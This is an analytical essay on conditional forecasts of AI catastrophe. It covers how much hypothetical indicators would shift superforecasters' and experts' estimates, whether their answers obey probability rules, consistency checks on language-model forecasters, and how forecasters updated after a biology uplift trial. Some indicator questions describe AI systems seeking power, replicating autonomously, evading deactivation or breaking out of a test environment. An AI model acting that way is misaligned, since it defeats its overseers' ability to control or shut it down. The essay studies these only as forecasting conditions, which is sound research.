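The superforecasters' best near-term indicator was the "warning shot" question, about AI systems locking many people out of things such as their assets or the internet. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but one forecaster's answers scored 25%. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The score was so high because half of the forecaster's estimated extinction risk came from cases where this very unlikely event occurs.

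The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would put the question below four others about events by 2030. Without the extreme answer, the average for all near-term interview questions would drop from 1.2% to about 0.8%, but they would still have a large advantage over platform questions.

McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in their averages because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is possible, but this outlier is weak evidence of a faction because the forecaster's answers were so unstable. In the one-minute round, the same forecaster's answers to this question, with the same wording, had implied a value of 1.8%. The value implied by their answers to a question about deadly pathogens moved the opposite way, from 43% to 1.2%, although the researchers had changed that question's wording in between.

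The highest score overall was also due to a single strong opinion. The question was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, followed by a response that experts judge ineffective. The researchers found no significant differences between the questions in the main survey in either group. The rankings are best treated as a list of candidates for a larger study.

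### Sixteen combinations

Two indicators may be signs of the same danger, so an analyst can't simply multiply their relative risks. The superforecasters' average relative risks for four of the leading indicators were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Their product is more than 1,400, which would raise the group's average baseline probability from 0.25% to over 350%.

The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about the four indicators jointly. These were the AI lockouts, the million deaths, a finding that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, and developers shutting down an AI that seeks power. Each can happen or not, so there are sixteen combinations. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of every combination and the risk of extinction in each. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the forecasters could see the baseline their answers implied.

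If all four happened, the group's risk estimate would be 10.7 times its baseline, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times. A simplified tree with only the pathogens and the million deaths gives a 2.82% chance that both happen, in which case the risk estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither happened, it would fall to about half the baseline.

That 0.94% baseline is much higher than the 0.25% from the main survey several months earlier. Two of the seven had raised their forecasts in the meantime, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. That forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the average of the seven. The researchers couldn't tell whether the news of those months or the exercise itself had changed the two forecasters' minds.

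### Harms, capabilities and alignment

Superforecasters and experts considered different events informative. The table shows the average share of the maximum value of information for some of the questions:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of assets, voting or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
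| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high and safety is neglected | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

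McCaslin and colleagues conclude that superforecasters changed their estimates more in response to questions about concrete harms, and experts more in response to questions about advanced capabilities and whether AI systems are aligned. They call the evidence weak. The experts never saw the question about a million deaths, so nobody knows whether they would have rated it even higher. Their top question would also resolve yes if nobody builds a powerful AI. On average it raised the experts' estimates and lowered the superforecasters', as one would expect if the two groups had different cases in mind. All the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the difference between the groups may reflect how worried they were more than their training.

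If the pattern is real, it's a problem for policies that rely on capability tests. Many superforecasters would hardly change their forecasts when a model passed a test and would wait for actual harm, but a safeguard that begins after a million deaths comes far too late. The experts would respond to some capabilities, but they also want to know whether a model does what its makers intend, which a capability test doesn't measure. Most of the events that would change the experts' forecasts are also far off. They rated events between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for events by 2030.

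Dangerous behaviour that stops short of harm might be a better trigger. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI ranked in the top half for both groups, but as worded it depends on the developer's decision. If a company noticed the behaviour and kept the model running, the condition would not be met. A trigger would have to refer to the behaviour itself, and someone other than the developer would have to look for it.

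People may also disagree about the direction of the change. The experts' estimates were on average 1.9 times as high after the lockouts. A reader of the study's summary found this surprising, because a frightening incident could push governments and companies to take the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question and that they may not have expected lockouts to provoke a strong response. In another of the institute's studies, a similar group would have lowered its estimate if AI had killed large numbers of people, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

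McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may give too much weight to capabilities and investment if they mainly monitor these for signs of existential risk. That suggestion doesn't extend to nearer harms, because an indicator is informative only about a particular outcome. In the biology study, the median forecast for an epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matches the best virology team. If forecasters gave a 5% chance that a model would pass this test in time, the risk after a fail would be 0.24%, and the test would provide about 3.3% of the maximum possible information. Among the superforecasters, only one near-term question about extinction scored higher, and only with its most extreme answer.

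### An evaluator's finding of dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation did well in a related project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people concerned about AI. They looked for events by 2030 that would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%.

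One of the strongest indicators they found was a question about ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR. It asked whether, by December 31, 2030, ARC Evals or a project with similar objectives would conclude that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things: devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". Participants first answered a version of this in about ten minutes, and later spent about an hour on a slightly reworded one. The medians were:

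| | Sceptics, 10 minutes | Sceptics, 1 hour | Concerned, 10 minutes | Concerned, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 1% | 1% | 40% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the finding | 0.25% | 1% | 20% | 25% |
| Risk without the finding | 0.15% | 0.10% | 12% | 22.8% |
| Share of maximum VOI | 0.05% | 0.90% | 1.74% | 1.35% |

In the longer round, the finding would have raised the median sceptic's forecast to ten times its starting value. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group already half expected such a finding. For them its absence would be good news, because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities appearing.

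As in the biology study, the medians can hide how much individuals would change their forecasts. The question's value for the median concerned participant was 1.35% of the maximum, among the highest for any near-term question, even though the concerned group's one-hour medians were close, at 25% with the finding and 22.8% without it.

Even this question would do little to reduce the groups' disagreement. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. One reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect it to change much. If they saw more than a 10% chance of someday raising it to 1% or higher, their current estimate would have to be above 0.1%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the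 future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, so events before 2030 can't provide much evidence about who is right.

Many other indicators were less informative. General progress in AI coding scored 0.48% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic, and faster US economic growth would not have changed either's forecast. For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. Such a change would probably mean that important evidence had emerged, but it doesn't help a tester choose what to test.

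Rosenberg and colleagues separate informative questions from "red flags", events that would be alarming if they happened, however unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3%. The sceptics gave this about a 0.25% chance, and the question's informativeness to the median sceptic was only 0.01% of the maximum. The concerned group's median after such events was 17%, below its baseline, but it had been 37% in the earlier ten-minute round. Whether the group saw the deaths as bad or good news for humanity's long-term survival seems to have depended on the wording or on how long people thought about it.

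### What would count as a finding

The evaluator question leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't say how often a strategy must work to be "effective", or whether one model needs all three abilities. If an evaluator found that a model can evade deactivation in a simulated network, people could disagree about whether this shows what it would do "in the wild". It is also unclear whether a company's internal testing team counts as a project with similar objectives.

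Participants objected to this kind of vagueness in a neighbouring question, about published examples of AI models pursuing goals such as acquiring resources because those goals help with almost any other. One concerned participant asked who would judge and called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" without an answer. Another thought such examples would be easy to produce and wouldn't change their mind much. The question had no value to the median member of either group, although both groups considered the underlying behaviour important.

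Vague criteria can also exaggerate or hide disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when people are asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, those who expect dangerous AI may picture it defying a powerful government, while sceptics may picture a harmless case that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

Later events can provide evidence on the evaluator question without settling it. For example, an AI model breaking out of a test environment would be evidence of the third ability. The condition would still require the other two abilities, and an evaluator would have to conclude that it was met.

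Such events also make the 2023 answers out of date, since participants gave them just after GPT-4's release. Suppose a sceptic starts with a forecast of 0.1%, gives the finding a 1% chance and would raise the forecast to 1% if it came. The question is worth 1.8% of the maximum to this person. If news about AI then raises the chance of the finding to 20%, while the forecasts with and without it stay the same, the sceptic's baseline rises to 0.27% and the question becomes worth 9.6% of the maximum. Researchers who want to know which tests are worth running now would have to ask again.

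## Whether the answers obey the rules of probability

A forecaster's answers are coherent if they agree with the rules of probability. For conditional forecasts, the most useful rule sets a minimum for the baseline. Harm together with a pass is one way for the harm to happen, so it can't be more likely than the harm itself:

P(H) ≥ P(pass) × P(H|pass)

This follows from the law of total probability. Adding P(fail) × P(H|fail) to the right-hand side makes the two sides equal, and that term can't be negative.

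If a forecaster's baseline is 0.3% and their conditional forecast is 1.5%, their P(pass) can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. At exactly 20%, all of the risk comes from futures with a pass, so P(H|fail) is zero. At 10%, futures with a pass contribute 0.15 percentage points of the baseline. The other 0.15 points must come from the 90% of futures with a fail, so P(H|fail) is 0.15% / 0.9, or about 0.17%.

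The limit on P(pass) is usually lower than 20%, because few people think a fail would remove the risk entirely. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk after a fail at 0.2%, from laboratory accidents and other causes unrelated to the test. Then 0.3% = P(pass) × 1.5% + P(fail) × 0.2%, and P(pass) has to be about 7.7%.

A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of a pass, a 1.5% risk of harm given a pass and a 0.3% risk of harm overall has contradicted themselves, because the first two figures imply an overall risk of at least 0.6%. The traditional way to show the problem is a Dutch book, which Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) describe in *From Prompts to Posteriors* as a set of simultaneous bets, priced at someone's own probabilities, that loses them money whatever happens. Such a set exists if and only if the probabilities break the rules.

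This forecaster should be willing to sell, for $3, a contract that pays $1,000 if the harm occurs. They should also be willing to pay 0.4 × 1.5% × $1,000 = $6 for a contract that pays $1,000 if the model passes and the harm occurs. If an opponent makes both trades with them, the forecaster starts $3 down. If the model passes and the harm occurs, the two $1,000 payments cancel out. If the harm occurs without a pass, the forecaster owes another $1,000. Otherwise neither contract pays, so the forecaster loses at least $3 in every case. Nobody bets against survey respondents like this, but a government that used the baseline for one decision and the conditional forecast for another would be acting on two incompatible estimates of the same risk.

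### Group figures that contradict each other

The 0.3% and 1.5% in the biology study are medians of a group, so the 20% limit doesn't apply to them. A group's medians can break the rule even when every member keeps it, as these three invented forecasters show:

| | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Baseline risk | Minimum baseline for this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
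| Second forecaster | 50% | 2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Third forecaster | 50% | 10% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Medians | 50% | 10% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Averages | 36.7% | 7.33% | 2.57% | 2.69% |

Each forecaster's baseline is a little above the minimum. The median baseline is far below the minimum implied by the other two medians, because the three medians don't come from the same person. No single forecaster thinks all three that a pass is 50% likely, that it would imply a 10% risk, and that the overall risk is only 1.1%. Averages break the rule too, though by much less.

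If a person is coherent, their chance of an event times its relative risk can't exceed 1, but the superforecasters' averages in the Conditional Trees survey broke this rule. For the question about AI systems locking people out of their assets or the internet, their average chance was 16% and their average relative risk was 13.4, which multiply to 2.1. The same outlier as before caused this, by giving a chance of 0.5% and a relative risk of 100. That answer is coherent (0.005 × 100 = 0.5), but it greatly raises the average relative risk and hardly affects the average chance. McCaslin and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by calculating the value of information for each person before averaging. They warn that the probabilities in their summary diagrams won't reproduce those values.

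A median for a single question is safe to publish as long as nobody combines it with another median. The researcher should calculate any quantity that combines several answers, such as the relative risk, for each person and then take the median. Here that gives a median relative risk of 1.8, while dividing the medians gives 9.1.

If readers need a full set of probabilities for the group, the researcher can average the forecasters' chances for each of the four combinations of pass or fail with harm or no harm. Each person's four chances add up to 100%, so the averages do too. The three forecasters put the chance of a pass with harm at 1%, 1% and 5%, and of a fail with harm at 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The averages are 2.33% and 0.23%, which gives a baseline of 2.57%. Dividing 2.33% by the average chance of a pass, 36.7%, gives a conditional forecast of 6.4% for harm after a pass. The same method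 gives 0.37% after a fail.

These figures are consistent with one another, but the method gives people who think a pass is likely more weight in the conditional forecast, although they may know no more than the others about what would follow one. One extreme answer can also dominate an average. Publishing every respondent's answers without names would let readers choose their own method of combining them.

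### Asking people to revise

McCaslin and colleagues built the rule into their survey. When a respondent submitted answers to a question, the software checked whether the baseline was larger than the chance of the event times the risk given the event. If it wasn't, a message prompted the respondent to revise. The message appeared at most once per question, but the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent at the end.

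A prompt like this catches misplaced decimal points and reminds people that their baseline should already allow for a pass, but it doesn't show which answer to change. The forecaster who gave a 40% chance of a pass, a 1.5% conditional forecast and a 0.3% baseline could make the answers consistent in three ways. Cutting the chance of a pass to below 20% leaves the relative risk at 5, while cutting the conditional forecast to below 0.75% or raising the baseline to above 0.6% brings it below 2.5. If people tend to change whichever number is easiest to edit, the survey's layout could affect the result. Researchers should therefore keep the original answers and ask respondents why they changed them.

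The check also accepts some strange answers. With a 19% chance of a pass, an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% after a pass are coherent, but they imply a risk of only about 0.02% after a fail. Many forecasters would reject that figure if they saw it, so a better prompt would show them the implied P(H|fail) and ask whether they believe it. The later survey on combinations displayed the implied baseline in a similar way.

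Checking one condition at a time can miss contradictions between conditions. Suppose a forecaster with a baseline of 0.5% considers two possible success rates in a laboratory trial, 10% to 20% and 20% to 30%. They give each result a 20% chance and say that either would imply a 2% risk. Each answer passes the check because 0.2 × 2% is 0.4%, which is below the baseline. But the trial can't produce both results, so together the answers imply a baseline of at least 0.8%. When the conditions cover every possible result, the researcher can check them all at once, because the answers, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the baseline.

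### Tests that overlap

Results that can occur together raise a different problem, because the separate answers don't settle what the joint answer should be. Suppose a forecaster's baseline is 1%, and each of two tests has a 20% chance of a pass and a relative risk of 3. In 10,000 futures, the harm occurs in 100. A model passes the first test in 2,000 futures, 60 of them harmful, and the same is true of the second. The risk after both passes depends on how the two sets of futures overlap:

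| How the tests are related | Futures with both passes | Harmful ones among them | Risk after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pass one always pass the other | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Passes are unrelated | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Harm after a pass needs both skills | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Multiplying the relative risks gives 3 × 3 × 1% = 9%, which is right only in the second row, where the two test results are independent both among all futures and among the harmful ones. Two virology benchmarks would be closer to the first row, since the second pass would add little information to the first. A test of laboratory skill and a test of attack planning might be closer to the third. Adding the two increases of 2 percentage points to the 1% baseline gives 5%, which is wrong in all three rows.

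The only remedy is to ask about combinations of results. McCaslin and colleagues did this for their four leading indicators, and the joint relative risk was far below the product of the separate relative risks. But each added test doubles the number of combinations, to 1,024 for ten tests, so a survey can cover only a few tests this way.

### Judging evidence before it arrives

It would be easier to expect coherent answers if people reasoned well about hypothetical evidence. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 450 people in the UK who had first answered questions to show they understood the task. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and gave the probability that the ball came from bag A. They did this ten times with different mixtures,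 and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus.

One group of 150 saw the ball before answering. A second group answered before seeing it, for both colours: what if it is blue, and what if it is orange? The third group also answered before seeing the ball, but for only one colour. The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is the same whether or not the ball is visible. The groups' answers were not equally good:

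| | Average distance from the correct answer | Pairs of answers that moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 6% |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 points | 8% |
| Imagined one colour | 11.2 points | 14% |

The last column counts violations of a basic rule of probability. If a blue ball makes bag A more likely, an orange one must make it less likely. Likewise, a forecaster who would raise their estimate after a pass must lower it after a fail. Aina and colleagues checked this by pairing answers about the same mixture. People who imagined only one colour broke the rule significantly more often than those who saw the ball. The evidence for a difference between the two groups that imagined the ball is weaker.

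Participants also tended to adjust their estimates too little. If the ball is λ times as likely to come from bag A as from bag B, the odds in favour of A should be λ to 1. Aina and colleagues estimated that participants' answers implied odds of λ^α to 1 instead, with α at 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour. With α at 0.63, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 85% moves them only to about 75%. If forecasters treat hypothetical test results the same way, their conditional forecasts will be too close to their baselines.

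Asking about both colours removed the extra error only when the two were equally informative. With 95% blue balls in bag A and 30% in bag B, a blue ball makes bag A 76% likely and an orange one makes it 7% likely. Someone who assumes the colours are equally informative would answer 76% and 24%. About one in seven pairs of answers about mixtures like this fitted that pattern. The results of a capability test are usually unequally informative too, because an expected fail should move a forecast much less than a surprising pass. Asking for P(H|fail) alongside P(H|pass) is still worthwhile because it exposes contradictions, but it may not make the answers more accurate.

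The researchers asked 38 economists to predict the result. Of these, 37% thought that imagining both colours would make people more accurate, 61% expected no difference, and only one expected it to make them less accurate. But the experiment gave participants every number they needed, and the starting probability was always 50%. Forecasters of AI harm have to supply the numbers themselves, so their errors may differ in size.

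### Noise and very small probabilities

Some psychologists explain incoherent answers as the result of a sensible process with errors in it. In the "probability theory plus noise" model of Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting those in which the event happens. They miscount each case with a small probability d, so the average estimate of a true probability p is

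(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p)

A small d hardly affects estimates for common events, but for rare ones it can contribute more to the estimate than the true probability does. If d is 1%, a true risk of 0.3% becomes an estimate of about 1.3%, and a true risk of 1.5% becomes about 2.5%. The relative risk shrinks from 5 to 1.9, although the person has made no mistake in reasoning.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for having imagined too few cases. If the event happens in M of N imagined cases, the estimate is (M + β) / (N + 2β), where β sets the strength of the correction. With β at 1, someone who imagines ten futures without an epidemic estimates the risk at 1/12, or 8.3%, instead of zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that this correction makes estimates more accurate but less coherent. For example, if someone imagines 20 futures for "an epidemic"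 but only 10 for "a pass and an epidemic", and no epidemic appears in either set, they will estimate 4.5% for the first and 8.3% for the second. These estimates break the rule that sets the minimum baseline, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *The samplr package* lists it among the systematic errors that a large body of research has found.

On this account, incoherent forecasters aren't necessarily careless. The evidence on whether coherent people are more accurate is mixed. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a positive relationship but notes that most earlier studies found none.

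Imagining cases can't work for risks as small as those in the biology study. If the true risk of an epidemic were 0.3%, someone who imagined 100 futures would have a 74% chance of seeing no epidemic in any of them. If the risk were 1.5%, the chance would still be 22%. Telling the two risks apart reliably would take many hundreds of imagined futures. Forecasters need another method, such as starting from historical frequencies or multiplying the probabilities of the stages of an attack, as Righetti did. McCaslin and colleagues list low probabilities among the reasons their forecasting tasks were unusually difficult.

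Rounding makes this worse. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest 0.1% and gives a baseline of 0.1% and a conditional forecast of 0.3%, the unrounded baseline could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% and the unrounded conditional forecast from 0.25% to 0.35%. The relative risk could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 7. Survey forms should accept several decimal places or answers such as "1 in 2,000", and researchers should ask forecasters to use them.

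Examples in the question can also distort small estimates. *The samplr package* describes experiments in which people gave the same event a lower probability when the question listed unlikely examples of it than when it listed likely ones. So if the baseline question mentions unlikely causes of an epidemic and the conditional question mentions likely ones, part of the difference between the answers will come from the wording. Both questions should describe the harm in the same words.

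### Consistency checks on language models

Coherence is much easier to test in language models than in human forecasters, because a model can answer thousands of questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten checks, each a rule that the answers to related questions should satisfy. One is the law of total probability. Another, the conditional check, requires P(pass) × P(H|pass) to equal P(pass and H). The researchers asked the model each question separately and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival candidates a 50% and a 60% chance of winning an election.

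OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the conditional check on 41% of the question sets taken from forecasting platforms and 66% of those written from news articles. It failed the total probability check in 47% and 45% of cases, respectively.

The limit for failing a consistency check suits elections but is too lenient for rare harms. Suppose a model gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance and "a passed capability test and an epidemic" a 0.6% chance. These answers can't both be right, because the second event can't happen without the first. Under Paleka and colleagues' formula, a trader's guaranteed profit from them is 0.0005, far below the 0.01 at which a model fails the check. The second figure could rise to about 2.3%, nearly eight times the first, and the model still wouldn't fail. Forecasts of catastrophe need a much stricter limit, or one based on the ratio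 of the two answers.

More recent models still give answers that contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock's next move on each of 100 occasions. On 48 of those occasions, a trader betting against its answers could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked, at least 20 times more than rounding could explain. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did very well on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. The results probably depend on both which rules are checked and how the questions are asked.

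Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they can't reason before updating. Models that could reason step by step and run code did far better, and got exactly the right answers in an invented world where the researchers had specified every probability. This is encouraging about models' arithmetic, but it doesn't help a model decide how likely an epidemic is given a virology result, since nobody can specify those probabilities.

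*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make related forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, consistent with each other. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking another model to reconcile them, without special training, also removed every inconsistency but made the score 4% worse.

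The best method was a model that the researchers trained to read GPT-5.1's reasons for each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. When they withheld the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%. This suggests that a contradiction is useful mainly as a prompt to re-examine the evidence, which supports asking human forecasters to explain their revisions. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test conditional forecasts.

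Paleka and colleagues found that the conditional check was a good guide to accuracy. Across the models they tested, violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check on total probability was a poor guide, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. The strong correlations may arise because better models are better at both forecasting and consistency. When the researchers adjusted one model's answers to satisfy a particular check, the answers improved on that check but did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate. Improving accuracy may be a better way to improve consistency than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although consistency wasn't a goal of the training.

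### Coherent and wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one on total probability. A person who answers 0.3% to every question about an epidemic, whether or not a model passes the capability test, also satisfies the rule for the minimum baseline.

More careful answers can be coherent and badly wrong too. The forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a pass has a baseline risk of 0.3%, with risks of 1.5% after a pass and 0.17% after a fail. Multiplying the three risks by ten gives 3%, 15% and 1.7%, which are also coherent and have the same relative risk of 5. But the first baseline implies an epidemic about once in 330 years, and the second about once in 33. Choosing between them requires evidence about epidemics, which comparing the answers with one another can't provide.

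An expert in the biology study could also have given perfectly coherent forecasts of the test itself and still been wrong by years about when a model would match the best virology team. Incoherence shows that at least one of a person's answers is wrong, which is a good reason to ask about them again. But it would be a mistake to give forecasters more weight just for being coherent, because people who answer 0.3% to every question would get a perfect score for coherence.

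## Whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would

Coherence concerns the probabilities a person holds at one time. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that the risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if a model passed the test, hears on Tuesday that a model has passed, and on Wednesday still puts the risk at 0.3%. Their answers may be coherent on each day, but a policymaker who relied on Monday's answer to predict the forecaster's view after a pass would have been misled.

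### The rule for updating

The standard rule for changing one's mind is called conditionalization. A person who learns that a model has passed, and learns nothing else, should adopt their earlier conditional forecast as their new forecast:

new P(H) = old P(H|pass)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a procedure. The person gives zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the others by a common factor until they add up to 100%. For the earlier forecaster who pictured 1,000 futures, a pass removes the 800 with a fail and leaves 200, of which 6 are harmful, or 3%, the same as the conditional forecast. A pass happens in all 200 remaining futures, so it gives no reason to favour one of them over another.

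The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller defended the rule with a Dutch book. Suppose this forecaster gives a pass a 20% chance and says the risk after a pass would be 3%, but plans to say only 1% if the model does pass. An opponent sells them two contracts. The first costs $30 and pays $1,000 if the harm occurs, with a refund if the model fails. The second costs $2 and pays $10 if the model passes. Both prices are fair by the forecaster's current probabilities. If the model fails, the forecaster gets the $30 back and loses $2. If it passes, they gain $8 on the second contract, but they now value the first at $10 and will sell it back at that price, losing $20 on it and $12 overall.

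The trick only works if the opponent knows the plan in advance. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) therefore says that people ought to plan to update this way, and it sets out to defend this rule without appealing to bets. It argues that someone who has to choose now how to respond to each possible result should expect to end up with the most accurate beliefs by planning to adopt their conditional forecasts. Answering a conditional question in a survey amounts to stating such a plan.

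Forecasters can have good reasons to depart from the plan, most commonly that they have learned something besides the test result. By the time a model passes the test, a government may have enacted a law on DNA orders, or other models may have turned out better or worse than expected. A forecaster who said 3% and now says 2% because of the law hasn't broken the rule, which applies only when the pass is all the forecaster has learned.

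The test result may also be uncertain. If the forecaster suspects that the test answers leaked and is only 80% sure that the pass is genuine, they should take a weighted average of their two conditional forecasts. With a risk of 3% after a pass and 0.5% after a fail, that gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.5%. This extension of the rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Forecasters sometimes realise that their earlier answer was a mistake, perhaps because they forgot how hard it is to buy the materials. They are right to abandon a number they no longer believe. But anyone can find a mistake in an old forecast once they dislike its consequences, so researchers should ask forecasters who depart from their plans why they did so, and whether they could have given the same reason before seeing the result.

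### A result that surprised the forecasters

Active Site's laboratory trial is the best opportunity so far to see what forecasters of AI harm do when a result arrives. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 76 novices had only the internet and 77 also had LLMs. They came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody gave them protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Five people in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, as did four in the LLM group.

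The median forecaster had expected success rates of 12% and 27%, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The people who ran the trial had assumed even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%, when they calculated how many participants they needed.

The result is very strong evidence against the 27% forecast. If each novice with LLMs had a 27% chance of success, fewer than one trial in a million would produce four or fewer successes. The result is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit, because with a 10% chance per novice, about one trial in nine would produce four or fewer. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

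Other results from the trial suggest that the LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks alone, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4. However, the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

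A forecaster who heard only the two headline percentages would therefore have more reason to lower their estimate of the danger than one who read the full results.

### How the outbreak forecasts moved

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were in, and 65 of them again three months later, after telling them the results. Both times they asked for the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. One of the people who ran the trial likewise writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat (METR, 2026).

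The figures that bear on how people updated come from different surveys:

| Median forecast | Value | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 2025 trial, internet only / with LLMs | 12% / 27% | Before the results |
| Outbreak risk | 0.3% | Before the results |
| Outbreak risk | 0.2% | After the results |
| Success with LLMs in a repeat in 2026 / in 2030 | 7% / 11% | After the results |
| Outbreak risk if 5% / 25% / 50% of the LLM group succeed in a 2026 repeat | 0.3% / 0.7% / 1.3% | Not stated |

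In their main text, Parry and colleagues give 0.3% as the median of all 77 forecasters before the results, but a footnote implies that this median was 0.2% and that 0.3% applies only to the 65 who came back. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is safe to use either way, because it compares the same 65 people.

The date matters more for the last row of the table, the risk curve, because only answers given before the results can count as a plan that the forecasters then followed or abandoned. Parry and colleagues say the answers were closer together in the later survey, so they must have asked these questions both times, but they don't state in the text which survey the three medians come from.

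If the curve does come from before the results, the forecasters had put the risk at 0.3% given a 5% success rate for the LLM group in 2026. They then learned that about 5% had succeeded in 2025. That is a little less reassuring, since it leaves models another year to improve, so their new forecast should have been 0.3% or slightly higher. It was 0.2%, which suggests that they lowered their forecasts by more than they had planned.

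A comparison of proportions suggests that the forecasters lowered their risk estimates less than they had said they would. They had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed in 2025, and after the results they expected 7% to succeed in a repeat. Interpolating on the curve, a drop from 27% to 7% should cut the risk from about 0.75% to 0.34%, or by more than half, but the median fell by a third.

The two comparisons disagree because the forecasters' baseline doesn't fit the curve. People who expected a success rate of 27% or more should have had a baseline of about 0.75%, but theirs was 0.3%. That gap would be incoherent in one person, but it can arise between group medians even if every forecaster is coherent. Rounding adds uncertainty because a reported fall from 0.3% to 0.2% could be a drop of anything from almost nothing to more than half. If forecasters gave the curve after the results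 came out, it describes a plan that nobody can check until someone repeats the trial. Either way, these figures can't show whether people updated too much or too little.

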